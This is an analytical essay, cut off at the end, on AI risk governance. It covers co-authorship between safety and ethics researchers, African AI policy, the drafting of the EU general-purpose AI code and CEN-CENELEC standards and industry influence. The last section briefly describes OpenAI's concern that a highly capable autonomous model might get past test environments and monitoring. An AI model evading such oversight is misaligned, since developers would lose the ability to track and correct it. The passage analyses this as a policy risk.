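However, 51% of the authors in the network had a mixed record, which seems inconsistent with such a sharp division. The three percentages are exactly consistent with each other if the network contains only two groups. This suggests the calculation either left out authors with mixed records or assigned each of them to one side. If it left them out, it shows that specialists rarely work with specialists from the other field, but it ignores the half of the network that might connect them. If it assigned them to a side, some collaborations counted as within one field involve people who work in both.

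Roytburg and Miller also argue that the connections between the fields are fragile, because the best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. But the figure was still 86% when they shuffled the field labels at random, so most of the concentration comes from a few prolific authors who connect researchers regardless of field. The distance between researchers is better evidence of a divide. Chains of at most five co-author links connect 16.9% of pairs from different fields, compared with 21.5% when the labels are random.

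People can read each other's work without writing papers together, so the network doesn't show that either field is ignorant of the other. But if a company or ministry asks one safety researcher to recommend colleagues for a committee on AI risks, the committee could easily end up with few people from ethics, and the reverse could happen if they ask an ethicist.

### African governments and long-term risks

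Critics of conference research most often complain that it neglects people whom AI already harms. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) found nearly the opposite gap in African AI policy. The study covered 35 speeches, press releases and public statements from ten countries and the African Union, and the AI strategies of thirteen countries and the Union.

AI risks can be divided into "proximate" risks, such as disinformation, biased algorithms and surveillance, and "structural" ones, such as the concentration of power, the weakening of democracy and advanced AI that pursues its own goals. All 13 AI strategies reviewed strongly emphasised economic development. Attention to safety was high in Nigeria's and Morocco's strategies, medium or medium-high in five others, and low in the remaining six. The risks that governments did discuss were mostly proximate.

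Iluobe and Selvan scored the documents by hand because they considered the collection too small and varied for a computer model. They don't report a check by independent raters, and their table gives each country one safety score, not separate scores for proximate and structural risks. Readers therefore have to rely on their description for the main finding, that structural risks get little attention. Their example from Kenya doesn't quite fit this finding, because the Kenyan strategy discusses data colonialism and the power of platforms, which sound like the structural risks of dependency and concentrated power. The finding is still plausible, but their conclusion that structural risks get "seemingly" no attention at all is too strong.

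The choice of documents also affects the result. Ethiopia's strategy scores medium-high on safety, but its speeches score low. Its prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, has said that "our slumber" worries him more than AI. A strategy may contain promises that a government can't yet keep, while a speech at an investment conference may omit risks that government officials take seriously.

One explanation is that governments short of money for health, schools and electricity reasonably give AI safety a lower priority. Crenson found a similar pattern in American cities, where leaders focused on industrial development tended to ignore air pollution. Iluobe and Selvan think this explanation is incomplete because disinformation and job losses are already happening, but this supports addressing proximate risks more than structural ones. Their other explanation fits the pattern better. Disinformation and privacy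 breaches have identifiable victims and suit existing regulations, whereas a minister who worries about concentrated power may not know what to put in a law.

A national government could also decide that international bodies should handle structural risks. Iluobe and Selvan agree that no country can handle these risks on its own. But only one African country belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes, so most African governments that leave these risks to international bodies will have little influence over what is done about them.

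### What a blank cell can mean

In an accurate map of which documents cover which risks, a blank cell shows that a document doesn't cover a risk, but not why. OpenAI moved persuasion to other policies, but it would probably get the same blank cell as a company that had never considered that risk.

Some researchers try to infer motives from the risks that documents omit. Franklin (2026), in *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, observes that developers' frameworks cover risks that overlap with their commercial interests and omit problems the companies contribute to, such as market concentration and job losses. Commercial interest may explain this pattern, but the pattern would also appear if companies listed the dangers they know how to test for. Their engineers can test whether a model helps with a weapon but not whether its maker has too much power. A researcher would need drafts, minutes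 or interviews to choose between these explanations.

Laws that don't mention AI may also cover AI risks, but AGORA includes only documents that directly and substantively address AI. Competition law can limit a company's power, environmental law can limit a data centre's pollution, and employment law can protect workers who lose their jobs. Centralisation of power, environmental harm and economic devaluation are three of the five least covered risks in the MIT map, so part of the apparent gap may come from leaving out the laws most likely to fill it. Finding out whether those laws work well enough for AI would require reading them and checking how courts and regulators apply them.

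Raters can also fill a cell by mistake. The Indian catalogue of AI risks explicitly excludes systems that escape human oversight, but a careless rater could count the mention as coverage.

Finally, a map has rows only for the risks on its list. According to Iluobe and Selvan, the MIT repository combines more than 1,700 risks from 74 earlier frameworks, so it is much less likely to miss a risk than a list by one company or government. But a risk missing from all 74 may have no row, so readers looking for blank cells won't notice the omission.

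## The drafting record of the EU code for general-purpose AI

Earlier drafts of a document sometimes show why it leaves out a risk, which a blank in a coverage map doesn't. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI went through three public drafts, in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, before the final version came out in July 2025. The drafters added notes to the second and third drafts explaining many of their changes.

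Companies can choose whether to sign the code. Signatories can use it to show that they are meeting their duties under the EU AI Act, although following it isn't conclusive proof.

### From six risks to four

The first draft listed six types of systemic risk, according to DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft of the General-Purpose AI Code*. The table traces them through the later versions.

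| Risk in the first draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Loss of control | Mandatory, as "loss of human oversight" | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Automated AI research | Part of loss of human oversight | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |
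| Persuasion and manipulation | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Large-scale discrimination | Mandatory | For consideration | For consideration |

The third draft of the code made large-scale discrimination an optional risk. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published on 19 December 2024, commits signatories to treating five risks as systemic, including large-scale illegal discrimination. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) has only four such risks and puts non-discrimination on a separate list "for potential consideration". Commentators disagree about which draft made the change, perhaps because the second draft also had an optional list, which included harm from "model malfunction or bias".

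Once discrimination was no longer a mandatory risk, other requirements also stopped applying to it. The second draft required a company to define risk tiers for every systemic risk it identified, including a tier it would consider unacceptable. The third draft required tiers only for the four mandatory risks, because stakeholders had told the drafters that tiers might not suit the others. A company that chose to assess its model for discrimination would therefore not have to decide in advance what level of risk was unacceptable.

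The drafters also rewrote the risks they kept. They expanded the category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks to include accidents as well as attacks, and narrowed the one for manipulation. In December, manipulation included campaigns that distort "public discourse, knowledge and behaviour". By March, the model had to enable a targeted distortion of people's behaviour that led them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken and was likely to cause significant harm on a large scale. An assistant that gradually shifts its users' opinions might have fitted the December description, but it fits the March one badly because the March version requires a decision, as does the Act's ban on manipulative AI. The final code fits this case better because it covers the distortion of beliefs as well as behaviour, but it requires the distortion to be "strategic".

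The third draft, in March, left some slow risks off its optional list. The second draft's list had included surveillance, human agency, and the danger of relying on so few models that one failure would affect everyone. Both lists gave only examples, so companies could still consider the missing risks, but they would have to think of them on their own.

### Who wrote the code

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees the rules on general-purpose models, chose the drafters for their expertise and independence, and required them to have no financial interest in the outcome. The third draft lists thirteen chairs and vice-chairs, who led four working groups: transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and governance. Matthias Samwald chaired the group on risk assessment, which covered the identification of systemic risks, with Marta Ziosi and Alexander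 Zacherl as vice-chairs.

About 1,000 stakeholders took part in the drafting, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). The drafters received 427 submissions to an opening consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. Participants had about two weeks to comment on the first draft, 27 days over Christmas for the second, and 19 days for the third.

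The *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024) asked participants to rate the draft measure by measure. They could give a low rating to a measure they disliked, but had to use a comment to argue that the drafters had overlooked a risk. In this respect the procedure was closer to a closed rule than an open one.

Model developers also had separate workshops with the chairs. These were under way by the second draft, but in March 2025, with one round of drafting left, the chairs were still only planning extra workshops for civil society and downstream companies. Consulting developers separately made sense because they know which tests are practicable and would have to carry them out. But they also had bargaining power that civil rights groups lacked, because the code is useful only if developers sign it, and a developer can refuse to sign or can sign only part of it. xAI,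 for example, signed only the chapter on safety and security, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

Once the chairs finished the code, the AI Office and a board of member states' representatives would assess whether it was adequate. The AI Office also gave legal advice during the drafting and inserted its own note into the second draft. In the note, it pointed out that the definition of systemic risk has to mean the same thing for every provider, including those that don't sign the code, so the list of risks might belong in the office's own guidelines. The list stayed in the code, but the office had warned participants that it might eventually take the list over.

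Any change is difficult to trace to a particular group because the drafters' notes often credit "stakeholder feedback" without identifying the stakeholders. For example, the drafters changed "loss of human oversight" back to "loss of control" because stakeholders found the original label clearer. In their note on removing discrimination, they gave only legal reasons and didn't mention feedback. Developers may have asked for the removal, but the separate workshops aren't evidence that they did. A researcher would have to compare each group's submissions with the changes.

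### The case for a short list

The drafters wrote that they had "sharpened" the list to focus on risks specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. Being specific to those capabilities is the first condition in the Act's definition of systemic risk. Discrimination harms fundamental rights, which the definition also mentions, but on the most natural reading a risk must meet both conditions, and discrimination is not specific to high-impact capabilities because much weaker models discriminate too.

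Three of the four mandatory risks meet the first condition fairly easily. The third draft gives as one example a model that can fully automate cyberattacks on the scale of a well-resourced state organisation, which an old or weak model can't do. Such a model also can't evade a developer's control or give serious help with a biological weapon. Manipulation is a harder case, because cheap models can already produce propaganda. The drafters emphasised manipulation through long conversations, where a more capable model would presumably have a larger advantage.

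They also argued that other rules dealt better with the omitted risks, some of which they called serious. They referred readers to the Act's rules on AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation (the EU's main privacy law), the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. They therefore left discrimination to these other rules without dismissing it as unimportant.

The Act's definition had not changed since December, when the same drafters produced a longer list, so it can't by itself explain the difference. The drafters had changed their criteria. In the second draft, they considered the legal definition alongside features such as speed and irreversibility, and three practical criteria: whether major international frameworks recognised the risk, whether developers could assess it, and whether anyone had already shown how to assess parts of it. Discrimination largely meets the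 practical criteria, since researchers have tested models for bias for years. In the third draft, the drafters dropped these criteria because whether a risk met them might change over time or depend on the company. They also explicitly required any risk added beyond the four to be specific to high-impact capabilities.

### The case for fundamental rights

A week after the third draft came out, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) objected to it in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). CDT pointed first to Recital 110, whose explanation of systemic risk mentions harmful bias, discrimination and harm to privacy. A recital creates no duties, but legislators who thought bias could never be a systemic risk would hardly have mentioned it there. A blanket exclusion of discrimination is therefore hard to defend, though this doesn't mean that every company must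 assess the risk for every model.

CDT argues more broadly that the drafters added an unnecessary second test. A model must already be highly advanced to fall under these rules, and CDT thinks the rules should then cover the large-scale harms it causes, whether or not they come from its most advanced abilities. If thousands of companies built products on one model that slightly favours men, the harm could be enormous even if none of the model's abilities were new. This is a sensible way to think about scale, and CDT notes that the Act itself treats systemic risk as increasing with a model's reach as well as its capabilities. But CDT's reading makes the words "specific to the high-impact capabilities" almost redundant, and courts are usually reluctant to read a law that way.

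Other parts of the Act fit CDT's reading better. Providers must report serious incidents, which include violations of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A company could have to report discrimination that it never had to look for, much as a developer in California may have to report deaths that its safety framework did not need to cover. Such a gap between duties is awkward but not contradictory, since reporting a harm is much easier than predicting it. CDT also found it "perplexing" that the Commission may write its own rules if technical standards neglect fundamental rights, while the code could neglect them without consequence.

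The Act requires the code to take account of international approaches, and CDT cites the *International AI Safety Report*, which recognises privacy and environmental risks as systemic. The comparison is somewhat awkward for the drafters because Yoshua Bengio chaired both that report and their working group on technical safeguards. The third draft's optional list does include the environment and non-human welfare, so CDT is mistaken that the draft omits environmental risk altogether.

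Bias may qualify even on the drafters' reading, under which a risk must be specific to the most capable models. CDT cites research in which larger models were more prejudiced against speakers of African American English, even as they became better at understanding the dialect. If some prejudice gets worse as models become more capable, the drafters can't dismiss all bias as a defect of weak models. They could answer that smaller models show the same prejudice to a lesser degree, but the same is true of help with cyberattacks, and cyber offence is on the list. If the test is how much the most capable models add to a danger, someone has to measure that for bias as well.

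The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, agreed that the drafters had narrowed the range of risks, though it welcomed changes that made it harder for companies to avoid independent assessment. Those assessments would not have helped with discrimination because, as CDT points out, the external assessors had to examine only the risks that a company had selected and did not have to check whether it had left any out.

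Industry also had complaints. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, objected that the draft still went beyond the Act's requirements and would use up limited resources for managing risk. If resources are limited, a long list of mandatory assessments could make each one shallower. The objection was general, so it doesn't show which risks industry wanted to drop.

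### Whether other laws fill the gap

Suppose a start-up builds recruitment software on a large developer's model, and the software ranks women below equally qualified men. The EU AI Act treats recruitment software as high-risk, so the start-up must manage the risk of discrimination. But according to CDT, this duty covers only risks that the start-up can reasonably reduce through its own system's design or by giving users adequate technical information. If the bias comes from the model, the start-up may not be able to remove it.

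The duty to examine training data for bias doesn't solve the problem either, because the start-up didn't train the model, and the developer that did isn't the provider of the recruitment software. Under the third draft, the developer had to document its measures for detecting bias in its data but did not have to share that information with the start-up.

The start-up can test its software on pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex, and switch to another model if the results are bad. It may be better placed than the developer to find the problem, since discrimination depends on how people use a model, and the developer can't foresee every use. But if every leading model has the same bias, switching won't help, and a hundred start-ups will each have to discover and work around a fault that one developer could have corrected. Many products will also fall outside the high-risk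 rules, probably including a general writing assistant that gives women more timid career advice.

The other laws have gaps too. The Digital Services Act applies to very large platforms and search engines, which many model developers don't operate. The Digital Markets Act covers only companies the Commission has designated as gatekeepers, and it doesn't require them to assess risks to fundamental rights. Privacy law applies to some models, but the EU's data protection authorities have said that anonymous models fall outside it and that anonymity must be judged case by case.

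CDT's criticism is therefore stronger on coverage than on the definition. The drafters' reading of Article 3(65) was defensible, but they were too confident that the risks they reassigned would be covered elsewhere.

### The duty to look for other risks

Under the third draft, a company had to assess a risk beyond the four mandatory ones if it could reasonably foresee that its model would pose the risk, and if the risk was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. CDT thought this actively discouraged companies from assessing risks to fundamental rights. The drafters had in effect presumed that the four mandatory risks were specific enough. Any other risk had to be shown to be specific enough, and the company that decided whether it was would also have to pay for the assessment.

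The final *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) kept the four mandatory risks but made the search for others more systematic. A company must now list risks that its model could pose, using five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, and society as a whole. The examples include discrimination, privacy and the environment, as well as two that the third draft did not list, public mental health and the concentration of power. The company then analyses the nature and sources of each risk and decides which are systemic. A risk must still be specific to high-impact capabilities to count as systemic.

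The critics got a better procedure but not the result they wanted. A company that follows the code has to consider discrimination and can no longer leave it out just because nobody raised it, but it can still decide after a short analysis that the risk isn't specific enough. In Bachrach and Baratz's terms, the final code turns a possible non-decision into a decision, which at least gives the AI Office some reasoning to examine.

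It is uncertain whether the objections caused this change. CDT wanted a change in this direction, but after the second draft stakeholders had also asked for a clearer process for identifying risks, and some of them may have just wanted to know what to do. In other respects, the final code became vaguer. Law firm Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* notes that the drafters cut details about companies' risk frameworks and relied more on general principles.

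Companies have some discretion over the mandatory risks as well. MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis* criticized the second draft for leaving providers considerable room to decide whether election interference was serious enough to count. A company can dispute how large a mandatory risk is, but it must still assess it.

The AI Office can influence the search without rewriting the code, because companies must take account of relevant information that it publishes or sends them. If it warned about discrimination in hiring, every signatory would have to consider that warning when it next drew up its own list. Changing the mandatory list takes longer. The chairs recommended a review every two years, with a faster procedure for emergencies, which they defined as imminent threats of large-scale irreversible harm. The faster procedure might be used for a new kind of cyberattack, but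 discrimination would almost certainly have to wait for the regular review.

### The first months of enforcement

The rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until August 2026, and it must wait until 2027 for models that were already on the market when the rules took effect (SCL, *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, 2025). Two months of enforcement is too little to show how strictly the office will interpret the duty to look for other risks.

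The published evidence about companies mostly predates those powers. OpenAI's compliance document of May 2026 lists only the four mandatory risks. OpenAI may have considered discrimination, privacy and the rest and concluded that none was systemic, or it may have given them little thought. The report that a signatory sends to the AI Office on each model should show which, since the third draft's notes call for companies to document there how they selected their risks. But the third draft also stopped requiring companies to publish these reports routinely, and called for publication only where it was necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The AI Office may therefore be able to tell whether a company considered a risk before leaving it out, even when the public can't.

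Companies don't necessarily treat even the four mandatory risks alike. The third draft required tiers for each, but OpenAI's document has none for manipulation.

The Commission has also set up a taskforce of signatories to discuss how to apply the code. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that participants at the taskforce's third meeting considered how to forecast when models will reach dangerous capabilities and how to identify scenarios of harmful manipulation. Manipulation is hard to measure, which was the best argument for OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion. That difficulty has now become a reason for companies to meet and work on better methods. Discrimination is easier to measure in many settings, but it has no mandatory place on the list, so signatories have no comparable reason to agree on how to measure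 it.

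## Who writes the standards, and what experts report about influence

The code of practice doesn't cover high-risk systems such as recruitment software. The EU leaves much of the detail for these systems to technical standards, which two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are writing for the Act. Their members are national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN. The two organisations set up a joint committee on AI, known as JTC 21, in 2021.

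### From a legal aim to a test

Since 1985, EU product laws have stated only essential requirements and left the technical details to standards. The Commission requests a standard and, if it approves the result, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. The law then presumes that a company following the standard meets the requirements the standard covers. As Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) points out, this is the easiest way to comply, so most companies will probably take it.

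The law's aims can be vague. Article 9 of the Act, for example, requires the risks that remain after a provider has taken precautions to be "acceptable". The committee has to turn such words into requirements that an inspector can check. In February 2026 the European Commission described its checklist for final drafts in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Under this checklist, requirements must be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, tests must be reproducible and objectively verifiable, and a standard should avoid interpreting the law.

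These demands are sensible, since two inspectors who check the same ladder should reach the same verdict. But they also limit what a standard can require. A committee can easily require recruitment software to log its decisions, but requiring it to treat applicants fairly is harder, because two inspectors could disagree about what is fair, and a committee that settled the matter would be interpreting the law. Even a committee that thinks unfairness is important may therefore require a procedure for dealing with it instead, or move the subject to the "informative" parts of the standard, which offer guidance that companies needn't follow.

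### The risk management standard

The Commission made its first request in May 2023, before the Act had passed, and amended it in 2025. The request covered ten subjects, including risk management. Work on the risk management standard, numbered prEN 18228, began on 9 April 2024, according to DIN's project record. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the committee's drafts and found problems with the standards' level of detail, structure and scope, and with how they fitted together.

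The committee finished its draft on risk management in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission with a revised scope, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (ETUC, 2026). The public could then comment through the national bodies. Finland's consultation ran from 10 May to 9 July 2026, according to the Finnish standards body SFS (2026), and Germany's ran from 11 September to 11 November. National bodies still have to vote on the final text, and the Commission has to assess it.

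Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reported in December that the first standard referenced in the Official Journal under the Act covered quality management instead. The committee has some time left, because the duties for most high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products on 2 August 2028, according to Mondaq's *Council Of The EU Gives AI Omnibus Final Green Light*.

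Outsiders can't find out who asked for the revised scope, or why, because CEN and CENELEC share working documents only with the bodies that take part. The code of practice's drafters, by contrast, published notes on their changes.

### Harm to rights in a format made for products

CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft released for comment, is based on established principles of product safety management and takes some definitions from a medical device standard. Risk combines the probability of a harm and its severity. A provider first identifies how people will use or foreseeably misuse its system, and what hazards could follow. It then estimates each risk, compares it with criteria for what is acceptable, reduces it where necessary, and evaluates what remains. After the product goes on sale, the provider keeps collecting information and updates the analysis.

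This works well for a factory robot that might crush a worker's hand. The manufacturer can estimate how often that will happen and how bad the injury would be, then add a guard and estimate again.

It is harder to apply to recruitment software. Suppose the software wrongly rejects one in fifty qualified women because of their sex. For a single applicant, that is a 2% probability of losing an interview, which a provider might well call acceptable. If 10,000 qualified women apply, it will wrongly reject about 200 of them, and it is practically certain to discriminate against someone. The provider's answer therefore depends on whether it considers one applicant or all of them. Under discrimination law, liability usually depends instead on whether there was a justification for treating people differently, and a low error rate isn't one.

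The committee's draft requires providers to apply the same process to health, safety and fundamental rights, and to set objective criteria for which risks are acceptable. But it specifies no acceptable levels for any risk, and its advice on setting criteria for interference with fundamental rights is in an informative annex. Legislators also left "acceptable" undefined, so providers will have to decide which risks are acceptable. For most high-risk systems, providers also assess their own compliance.

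The draft covers damage to property, the environment or critical infrastructure only if it can affect people's health, safety or rights. This matches the Act's concerns for high-risk systems, but it means a provider can consider a harm to society only by describing it as a harm to particular people.

The format still has good arguments in its favor. The Act is structured like a product-safety law, and providers and inspectors already know how to use the method. The draft ties acceptability to a system's intended purpose, and no single figure could suit both exam marking and border control. A committee of technical experts also has no mandate to decide how much discrimination Europeans should tolerate, so its critics would have a stronger complaint if it had set a percentage.

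A procedure can also help victims. Natalia Giorgi, who represents ETUC in standard-setting, told Corporate Europe Observatory that standards should benefit rights and could settle what happens after a suspicious decision, such as who gets the data and who reads the report. Sebastian Hallensleben, the committee's chair, admitted that standards which focus on process make it harder to enforce an outcome. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a long-time participant, warned that a company could complete every step and still cause the harm. A provider that follows the draft should be more likely to notice that its software rejects women, but the draft can't guarantee that the software stops doing so.

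### Who sits on the committee

CEN and CENELEC don't publish the names of the people who write these standards, and a code of conduct forbids participants from revealing each other's identity or affiliation without consent. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, therefore searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee. It added people named in colleagues' posts or in online profiles for talks and conferences.

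It found 143 people, of whom 55% worked for companies (54) or consultancies (24). Another 23 came from academia and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. It also counted the members of three national committees that publish lists.

| Committee | Industry | Academia | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| JTC 21 (143 people found) | 55%, including consultancies | 16%, including think tanks | 9% |
| France | More than half | 18% | 4% |
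| United Kingdom (89 members) | More than half | About 20% | 2% |
| Netherlands (52 members) | 58% | Not given | Not given |

The figure for JTC 21 is the least certain. The Commission told the campaigners that more than 200 experts were involved, and ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) puts the number at over 300. If there are 300, the search found fewer than half of them, and the true share of companies and consultancies could be from 26% to 78%, depending on who the others are. Consultants looking for clients also have an obvious reason to advertise their membership online that civil servants lack, though Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to think that some people were more likely than others to mention it.

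The committee's task group on inclusiveness, which ETUC leads, also surveyed the committee's members in March 2025. Citing the results, the European Commission says that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of the experts. The results are on an internal platform, and the Commission gave no numbers or response rate. Two months before the survey, it had told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry was still the majority.

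The two counts may conflict less than they seem to. If the 24 consultants had called themselves independent, companies would make up only 38% of the 143, and everyone else more than half. The disagreement would then be about whom consultants represent, which the committee's rules leave unclear because they don't require consultants to declare publicly who pays them.

The counts for the national committees are more reliable because they come from published lists, and they are probably more important because national bodies vote on draft standards. The four organisations that EU law recognises as representatives of small businesses, consumers, workers and environmental interests can join the discussion but have no vote. A multinational can join the national body of every country where it has a branch. One anonymous expert described watching people from seven countries raise their hands to make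 very similar points, and later realising that they all had the same manager. This is one person's recollection, but Camille Dornier, who followed the committee for a European consumer organisation, also remembered experts from different countries defending their shared employer's comments.

Membership is also a poor guide to who does the work. An officer of one national committee estimated that about twenty people follow its work and at most five write the standards. According to Shrishak, the first contributions matter because a working group often starts with an empty page and an open call for text, and a company with an existing internal policy can submit it. Like the setter in Romer and Rosenthal's model, the company then decides what the others react to, although here they can amend it.

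Small companies also complain about the imbalance. *Making digital regulation work* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) lists unequal participation and influence in the committees among the problems for AI providers. Kilian runs a company that tests AI and sits on the board of the German AI Association, so the complaint comes from within industry as well as from its opponents. This suggests that "industry" is too broad a category, because a start-up and Microsoft may want different standards.

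### The cost of attending

Participants usually have to pay a membership fee to a national body and cover their own travel and hotels. Even a copy of the draft on risk management costs at least €173.40 in Germany, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). Participants also need time. Giorgi said that combining members' feedback while attending meetings was a full-time job, and one non-profit participant waited nine months for access to documents.

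The EU pays part of these costs. The Commission reports average annual grants of €1.65 million for the small-business organisation, €1.37 million for the consumer one, €833,000 for the environmental one and €366,000 for ETUC. These grants must cover all the organisations' standards work, from toys and machinery to AI. A Commission evaluation found that EU money offsets most of their costs, but that the long process and the expense of taking part remain among their main difficulties.

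People who can't afford to join can still respond to the public consultation, which is open to stakeholders who don't belong to their national standards body (ETUC, *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12*, 2025). But by then the committee has a complete draft, and it planned strict time limits for dealing with comments. A trade union could easily get a sentence changed at this stage but would struggle to replace the whole method.

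### What 17 experts said about American policy

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, studied industry influence in the United States, focusing on regulatory capture. They define capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers. By this definition, a weak law that legislators wrote without help from companies isn't capture, and neither is a good law that companies lobbied for.

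They interviewed 17 experts on AI policy and recorded which forms of influence came up.

| Form of influence | Interviews | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steering policymakers towards or away from particular problems, or setting default standards and measurements |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbying, meetings, testimony and other direct participation |
| Academic capture | 10 | Directing research or promoting particular researchers |
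| Information management | 9 | Withholding information or choosing what to release |

Their "agenda-setting" category includes framing and the choice of measurements, as well as control over which problems officials consider. A category this broad will come up more often than a narrow one. The 15 would include both an expert who thought companies had kept job losses off the agenda and one who thought they had persuaded officials to adopt a convenient benchmark.

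Wei and colleagues chose their experts from academia, government and civil society, so the study includes no views from inside the companies. That is reasonable for learning what outsiders have noticed, but people who worry about industry influence may also be the most willing to discuss it. The 15 out of 17 result is also not an estimate of what experts in general believe. Even if the 17 had been a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 64% to 99%.

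The larger limitation is that the interviews record only perceived influence. An expert may see a company recommend voluntary commitments and an official adopt them, without knowing whether the official had already decided to. Experts may also miss influence that is hard to observe, as when officials drop an idea because they anticipate the industry's reaction. Wei and colleagues also cite figures showing that the number of lobbyists working on AI rose by 120% in 2023 and that industry organisations hired 85% of them. But these figures measure lobbying effort rather than influence, and companies may hire more lobbyists because they are losing.

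The experts mainly worried that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasised some goals at the expense of others. The last worry fits both complaints about AI governance, since companies could in principle push attention towards catastrophe or away from it, but the counts don't show which they had done.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group with a firm view of the matter, interviewed more than ten people active in European standard-setting. These interviews are later and closer to the drafting. Several interviewees spoke anonymously, and the group selected and quoted them, so the interviews are most useful where they describe particular events that someone else can check.

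### Whether industry gets what it wants

Companies know things an AI standards committee needs to know, such as which tests are possible and how a system fails in use. Without companies, a committee could write a requirement that no one knows how to meet. Wei and colleagues call industry's participation in policy essential, and regard some influence as desirable because it gives regulators expertise and a better understanding of the technology. The Commission adds that companies are the main users of standards.

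Counting seats can't show who controls the result. The small-business organisation convenes the working group responsible for the risk management standard. Microsoft officers regularly head at least three national delegations, but they must present the position their national committee has agreed. To find out whether companies get their way, a researcher has to compare what the companies wanted with what the committee adopted.

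An anonymous expert who sat on both the European and the international committee said that large technology companies pushed hard for the EU to use ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. A Microsoft employee had edited the standard. It treats risk mainly as risk to the organisation, whereas the Act is concerned with risk to people. The expert feared that companies could use the standard's definition of risk to balance human rights against profit.

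Despite their seats and experience, the companies did not get the definition of risk they wanted, at least once the Commission, which has the final veto, had taken a position. The Commission ruled the international standard unsuitable, and the committee wrote its own standard on quality management, borrowing from the international text where it fitted. That standard was the first to be referenced in the Official Journal. The draft on risk management likewise states that it is not meant for managing risks to organisations.

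The dispute delayed work on quality management by more than a year, so the losing side may still have gained something. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected that the delay was deliberate but offered no proof.

The draft's lack of acceptable risk levels is harder to interpret. Hallensleben said that many stakeholders prefer best-practice standards to enforceable requirements, and a provider that sets its own criteria has more freedom than one that must meet a fixed limit. But a committee without companies might have produced the same text, since the Commission tells standard-writers in its checklist not to interpret the law. Minutes and earlier drafts could show whether anyone proposed limits and who objected.

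Corporate Europe Observatory asked for the minutes of the working group responsible for this standard, and for participants' affiliations. The Commission replied that it didn't hold them. It later argued that releasing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, and that applying the rules for its own expert groups would exclude AI providers because of their conflicts of interest. That is a good reason not to adopt the conflict-of-interest rules, but publishing participants' employers would not exclude anyone.

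In April 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, credited the Commission with efforts to make the process inclusive but said that access to agendas, minutes and the committee's composition remained unresolved (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*). In November she asked the Commission to secure more transparency in the development of the standards (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

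## What the 2026 agent incidents did to the list of recognised risks

A standards committee can take years to settle how to treat a risk, but an accident can change what officials pay attention to within a week. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), Kingdon called such accidents focusing events. Thomas Birkland, who studied oil spills, earthquakes and nuclear accidents in the 1990s, defined the term more strictly. A focusing event must be sudden and fairly rare, and officials and the public must learn about it at roughly the same time. It must also do harm, or reveal that greater harm is possible, and the harm must fall mainly on one place or group. An oil spill fits this definition well, but an AI assistant that gradually shifts its users' opinions hardly fits it, because the harm doesn't happen on any particular day.

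Kingdon thought that a disaster seldom puts a subject on the agenda unless it confirms a worry people already had or follows similar events. When the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in 1989, Congress had been arguing about liability for oil spills for more than a decade, and it passed a law the next year. To judge what an AI incident changed, one therefore has to know which risks people had already recognised.

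### A safeguard that depended on an untracked capability

In the 2025 Preparedness Framework, long-range autonomy (a model's ability to act at length without human direction) was only a Research Category, with no threshold. But OpenAI mentioned it in the entry for cybersecurity, which was a Tracked Category. One risk of a model with High cyber capability was that it would make cyberattacks more common. Another, which arose only "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, was that the model might get past the closed test environments and monitoring that OpenAI relied on. The company could then lose its ability to track every other risk.

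In the next column of the same table, OpenAI required safeguards against misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) for large-scale internal deployment. That column didn't mention autonomy.

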